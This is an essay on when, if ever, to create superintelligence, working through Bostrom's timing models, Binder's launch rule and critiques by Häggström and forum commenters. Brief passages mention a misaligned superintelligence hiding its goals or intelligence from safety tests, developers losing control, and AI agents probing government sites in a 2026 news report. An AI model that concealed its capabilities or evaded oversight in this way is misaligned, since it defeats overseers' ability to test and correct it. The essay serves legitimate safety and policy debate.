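
Even a superintelligence with human-friendly goals might create workers that suffer. If it cared only about humans, it could look after us perfectly and be indifferent to its workers' pain. If it wanted to maximize total happiness, it might use suffering workers to settle the galaxies sooner rather than spend time designing ones that feel no pain. Sotala and Gloor's concern applies at least in part even if Soares's doubts about machine consciousness are justified, because a superintelligence that felt nothing could still build workers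 that feel pain.

The main reason for hope is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. People keep animals in factory farms because it produces meat cheaply, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman has argued that if a civilization could create pleasure as efficiently as suffering, even a slight preference for pleasure would result in more pleasure than suffering overall. Extortion is an exception, since an extortionist gains from threatening what others most want to avoid. Shulman's argument also concerns the total, so it offers little comfort to people who think that extreme suffering can't be outweighed.

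### What failed alignment would cost

A single number, v, can express these disagreements. Let a future under a human-aligned superintelligence be worth 1, an empty universe 0, and a future under an unaligned superintelligence v. If alignment fails, the loss is 1 − v. Reducing the chance of failure by ten percentage points therefore raises the expected value of the future by 0.1 × (1 − v).

| Value of the unaligned future (v) | Cost of failure | Gain from making failure ten points less likely |
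|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Someone who accepts Barnett's argument might set v, the value of an unaligned future relative to an aligned one, at 0.9. An asteroid that left the universe empty forever would then be ten times as bad as failed alignment, because it would leave no AIs to create anything of value. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, v is close to 0 and the two disasters are about equally bad. If suffering outweighs everything good in the unaligned future, so that v is −0.5, failed alignment is 1.5 times as bad as the asteroid.

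Few people can be certain which figure is right. Someone who gave each of the three a one-third chance would expect v to be about 0.13, so failure would lose about 0.87. A person would therefore need considerable confidence in AI successors, not just an open mind about them, to consider failed alignment a small loss.

v can also be high because humans would do badly, even if AIs would do badly too. If humans would achieve 10% of the best feasible value and unaligned AIs 9%, v is 0.9, though either future would waste at least nine tenths of what was possible. If humans learned to achieve 90% while the AIs stayed at 9%, v would fall to 0.1. People who expect humans to get better at using the future should therefore expect to lose more by giving up control of it.

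The value of v changes again for those who count only people alive today. An AI that killed everyone would then make v 0 or less, however happy its own descendants were. An AI that took control, cured ageing and treated people well could bring v close to 1, unless those people strongly minded losing control.

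## Whether to create it now, later or never

If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would lose most of the future's value, people have a good reason to wait until they know how to give it the right ones. But while they wait, galaxies move out of reach, other dangers remain and people die. How long they should wait depends largely on which of these losses they count.

### One percentage point against ten million years

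Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates that every second of delay loses 10²⁹ potential lives. It still argues against haste, because an existential catastrophe would lose those lives in every later second as well.

He gives only the outline of the calculation behind his figure of ten million years for one percentage point of risk, but it is easy to fill in. Suppose a civilization could use its resources for T years and would create the same value in each of them. Let P be the probability that it avoids an existential catastrophe, so that the expected value is proportional to P × T. If a delay of d years raises this probability by Δ, the expected value becomes proportional to (P + Δ)(T − d). The delay exactly pays for itself when

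d = ΔT / (P + Δ)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, Δ is 0.01 and P is 0.99, d is ten million years. If P is 0.5, d is almost 20 million years, because the same percentage point is then a larger share of humanity's chances.

The formula does not include the number of lives in each year. If the universe could hold a million times as many people, the losses from delay and from catastrophe would both be a million times larger, so the size of cosmic waste gives no reason to prefer speed to safety. On the impersonal view, it makes both matter far more than almost anything else, and the long life of galaxies is a reason to favour safety.

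Ord's figures for the expanding universe give an even longer delay, because losing 1% of the reachable galaxies would take about 50 million years. If alien civilizations were approaching from 200 million years away, one percentage point would still justify a delay of more than a million years.

The result depends on valuing distant lives as much as present ones. Bostrom says it still holds if we discount the future somewhat, but not if we discount it at a constant annual rate. At 1% a year, a future that starts one year later is worth about 1% less, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay.

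The argument for delaying superintelligence to reduce its risks assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose that each year brings a one-in-10,000 chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. A century of waiting would then add about one percentage point of risk, cancelling the benefit of a delay that made superintelligence one percentage point safer. That one-point reduction would be worth a delay of ten million years if lost time were the only drawback, but nobody could safely wait that long in a dangerous world.

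### When to stop waiting

A simple model that Binder published in 2021 weighs the dangers of waiting against the danger of superintelligence itself. Let h be the yearly risk of an unrelated existential catastrophe, and r the risk that superintelligence causes one if people launch it at time t. The chance of a good outcome is

e^(−ht) × (1 − r)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate h, but safety research raises the second. Bostrom summarizes Binder's rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. The rate of safety improvement here is the proportional growth rate of the chance of success, 1 − r.

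If research makes r fall at a steady proportional rate λ, people should launch when

r = h / (h + λ)

If the risk from launching a superintelligence (r) starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year (λ), and the background hazard (h) is 0.1% a year, its builders should wait until the risk is about 1%, which would take about 39 years. If the background hazard were 1% a year, they should launch at a risk of about 9%, after 17 years.

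People who care only about their own survival should use a much higher hazard, because they will probably die of something else within decades. At 2.5% a year, by the same formula, they should launch when the risk falls to 20%. Safety research that cut the risk from 30% to 15% might therefore lead a developer with this goal to launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

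### The choice between now and never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out what would be best for people alive today, starting with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. If these risks stay constant, life expectancy is 1/m₀ or 1/m₁ years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases expected quality-adjusted life when

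(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk:

x < 1 − q₀m₁ / (q₁m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If those years were no better than present ones, creating superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

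| Life expectancy after success | Life is equally good | Life is twice as good | Life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the result depends heavily on curing ageing. In the first row, superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and does not improve quality of life, so a one-in-three risk of death would cancel the whole gain.

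### How long people alive today should wait

People who can also choose a launch date have to compare deaths during the wait with the lives that safer technology would save. With no discounting and no change in the quality of life, the expected number of remaining years is highest if they launch when the risk has fallen to

r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

This is almost Binder's formula, with a person's own risk of death in place of humanity's. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Anyone who starts below it should launch at once. These are Bostrom's best waiting times for several starting risks:

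| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

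A reader noticed that the figure of 14.3 years in Bostrom's table, for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, is a misprint for about 31.4 years.

People should wait longest when safety improves slowly. If it improves quickly, the danger soon passes, and if it doesn't improve at all, they gain nothing by waiting. If the risk starts at 99% and never falls, they should never launch, because the risk stays above the 97% threshold.

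Discounting changes these results because most of the benefit lies centuries away. If people care 3% less about each successive year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never therefore falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, discounting matters less, and the best wait rises only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

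If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour speed, because waiting postpones the better years. Suppose life would be twice as good, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 6.7 years at 3%.

Bostrom also allows that a tenth century of life may be worth less to someone than a first. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His standard estimate of this caution, taken from health economics, lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. But someone this cautious would still accept the coin flip for about 2.6 times as much life, adjusted for quality and discounting. They would also end the 8.4-year wait while the chance of everyone dying was still about 21%. Anyone who would refuse that coin flip has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's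 figures suggest.

The averages also hide conflicts between people. Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life expectancy. Someone with ten years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. The poor and the sick also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

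The view that a life is complete at about 70, and that further years add little, would favour the young. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible because old age now often means illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

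### Hurrying to the harbour

Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn more from a finished system than from theories about it, because they could test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with their research.

In one of Bostrom's examples, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during the five years the capability takes to arrive, reaching about 39%. Once the system exists, further work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, bringing it to about 20%. Over the next five years the risk would fall by 5% a year, which would remove less than a quarter of what was left. With 3% discounting and his other standard assumptions, the best pause lasts for the first 16 months after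 the system is ready.

If people could have the capability immediately, then on these assumptions it would be even better to skip the five years and begin a 16-month pause at once. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the launch would come five years sooner. Bostrom's advice to hurry accepts a higher chance of killing everyone, because fewer people would die before the launch.

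The advice depends on the burst of progress after the capability arrives, and Bostrom assumes the rates of progress rather than measuring them. He also assumes that hurrying adds no danger of its own, but a faster project could provoke rivals to race, and they might leave it unable to pause.

The pause would be more useful if its length depended on evidence. In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner when the tests go well. The tests in Bostrom's model can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

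Real tests could also miss the most dangerous systems. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or the extent of its intelligence.

A late pause is also hard to time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife, where someone who grabs too early gets hurt and someone who grabs too late misses. Developers who pause too early lose the benefit of studying the finished system, but if they wait too long, they may already have lost control of it.

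### What a count of life-years leaves out

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk x could stand for the share of humanity that dies, not just the chance that everyone does. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper used this to attack the simple model. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 years they have left now, so the model would favor the launch even though most people would find it monstrous.

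Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include diminishing returns to longer life. He added that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that people who care about equality would object to such an unequal result.

These replies explain why the bargain seems wrong, but they don't make the original gamble look much better. People who launch a machine they believe has a 97% chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology advance. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the bargain, because 3% of humanity could rebuild civilization, while the gamble would probably leave nobody. The commenter pointed out that the problem remains in models that recommend waiting. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year,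 people who want the most expected years of life should launch while the risk is still 32%.

Another objection is that people want their children to live and humanity to continue, as well as wanting long lives for themselves. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting and concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that wanting humanity to survive would matter, but left it for an analysis of existential risk. He also said he was working out the consequences of the person-affecting view because it might form part of a better view, without defending it as correct.

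Even a weak concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait. Another commenter considered people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, their best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from almost 19% to about 6%. They would still expect to live for about 1,008 more years instead of 1,120. Because a ten-year difference in timing reduces life expectancy so little, Bostrom's short delays are an unreliable guide for anyone with even a modest interest in the future.

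His model also treats every failure as death, but some failures could be worse. Commenters worried that people might live in permanent servitude to an AI or its owners. If every failure instead gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%. If a tenth of failures did this and the rest killed people, it would fall to about 88%.

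The calculation could change just as much if people can live longer without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI, will cure ageing in time for people alive today. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would then be

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400 = 312 years

and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 78%. With a 50% chance of such a cure, it would fall to 49%.

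A critic objected that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side issue and never estimates its probability. Bostrom does model a sharp fall in the death rate once the capability for superintelligence exists. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. He agreed in the comments that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that progress has been slow and treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. Preserving people's brains until a cure exists might also help, though very few people now choose this.

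Häggström's main complaint is about who decides, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. He thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, and that overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent because that would amount to a total ban.

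Bostrom told another critic that it is possible to compare the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the surgical analogy makes it more obvious that consent is missing, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent however good the odds are. A long delay would also impose deaths on people who had not agreed to it, so a vote would have to offer both proceeding and delaying. A vote would still be fairer than leaving the decision to a company.

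Häggström also accuses Bostrom of defending a narrow technical claim while encouraging a much bolder one. Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy, but he ends by advising readers to move quickly towards the capability. This advice goes further than the analysis supports, because the analysis leaves out future generations and the politics of a race.

### The case for a ban

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help the world prepare for superintelligence.

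They argue for a ban because they think any superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge, but nobody would survive this failure to try again. If one company stopped alone, its competitors would overtake it. If the ban didn't cover hardware and algorithms, both would keep improving until small groups could build a dangerous system in secret.

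Someone who accepts their view of the danger could reach a similar conclusion from Bostrom's own model. With a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 36 years if safety improves by 1% a year and 58 years if it improves by 0.1%. A discount rate of 3% raises these waits to 97 and 825 years. But if safety improved by 10% a year, the wait would be only about 16 years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is now and how quickly people can make it safer, rather than about ethics.

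Bostrom's objections to a ban are mostly practical. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. An exemption for national security would push AI research towards the military, and a treaty without strict inspection would leave the research to countries that cheat or refuse to join. Strict inspection might require a global authority that could become totalitarian. If AI training stopped while computing kept improving, the eventual restart could be sudden and dangerous.

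A commenter answered that most of these are ways for a pause to fail, and that a successful pause would also cover hardware and algorithms. Controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not led to a world dictatorship, and the commenter thought large data centres would currently be no harder to control. This is less reassuring over the long term, because much smaller machines may eventually be able to do the same computation.

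Bostrom would prefer that a developer with a technological lead use some of it to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says the leading companies are only months apart. In his example, four months would be enough to remove about 30% of the risk if the leader already had the finished system. Yudkowsky and Soares think decades of research are necessary, which a four-month pause would not allow.

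### What abstaining for ever would cost

A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone choosing this. Officials might postpone a launch each year because the immediate danger always seemed to outweigh the distant benefit. Bostrom adds that waiting would always suit the people in charge if each group was healthy and fairly young and was replaced before it grew old.

On the person-affecting view, how much people would lose by never creating superintelligence depends mainly on whether it would cure ageing. Suppose launching it had a 20% risk of killing everyone. If success cured ageing and raised the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching would give them 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years, so they would lose 1,080 by never launching. If success raised it only to 60 years, launching would give them 48, so they would lose just eight. If ordinary medicine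 was going to cure ageing soon anyway, they might lose nothing.

On the impersonal view, choosing never to create a superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died because of it. A comfortable civilization that never left the Solar System would probably meet Bostrom's definition of such a catastrophe. If humans could settle the galaxies without superintelligence, they would lose much less by never creating it.

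Without a superintelligence, humanity would also have to survive without its protection. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Any launch with a reasonable chance of success would then be better than never launching. But the risk might fall as institutions and defences improved. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every 200 years, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 75%. If humanity could also achieve everything it wanted without superintelligence, a launch would be worthwhile only if its risk of failure were below about 25%, or somewhat higher for someone who gave the unaligned future a positive value, v.

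A temporary ban can be worthwhile even if it might become permanent. Suppose a launch now has a 70% chance of success, and a 50-year ban would raise this to 90% without adding other risks. If a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the temporary ban is worthwhile on the impersonal view as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 22%. People who mainly want to prevent astronomical suffering might consider a permanent ban much less bad than a classical utilitarian considers extinction, so they could accept a higher chance that the ban becomes permanent.

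### The debate on pace in 2026

Häggström directed his essay at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as well as at Bostrom. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had described many ways AI could go wrong but insisted on pressing ahead. Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage him to do so without asking anyone else.

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first of these and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied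 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported that US President Donald Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI. A global ban therefore had little prospect of American support.

At least one company has nevertheless paused on its own. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The length of the pause therefore depends on evidence instead of a fixed date, as it does under the policy in Bostrom's testing model. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, while its competitors remain free to continue.
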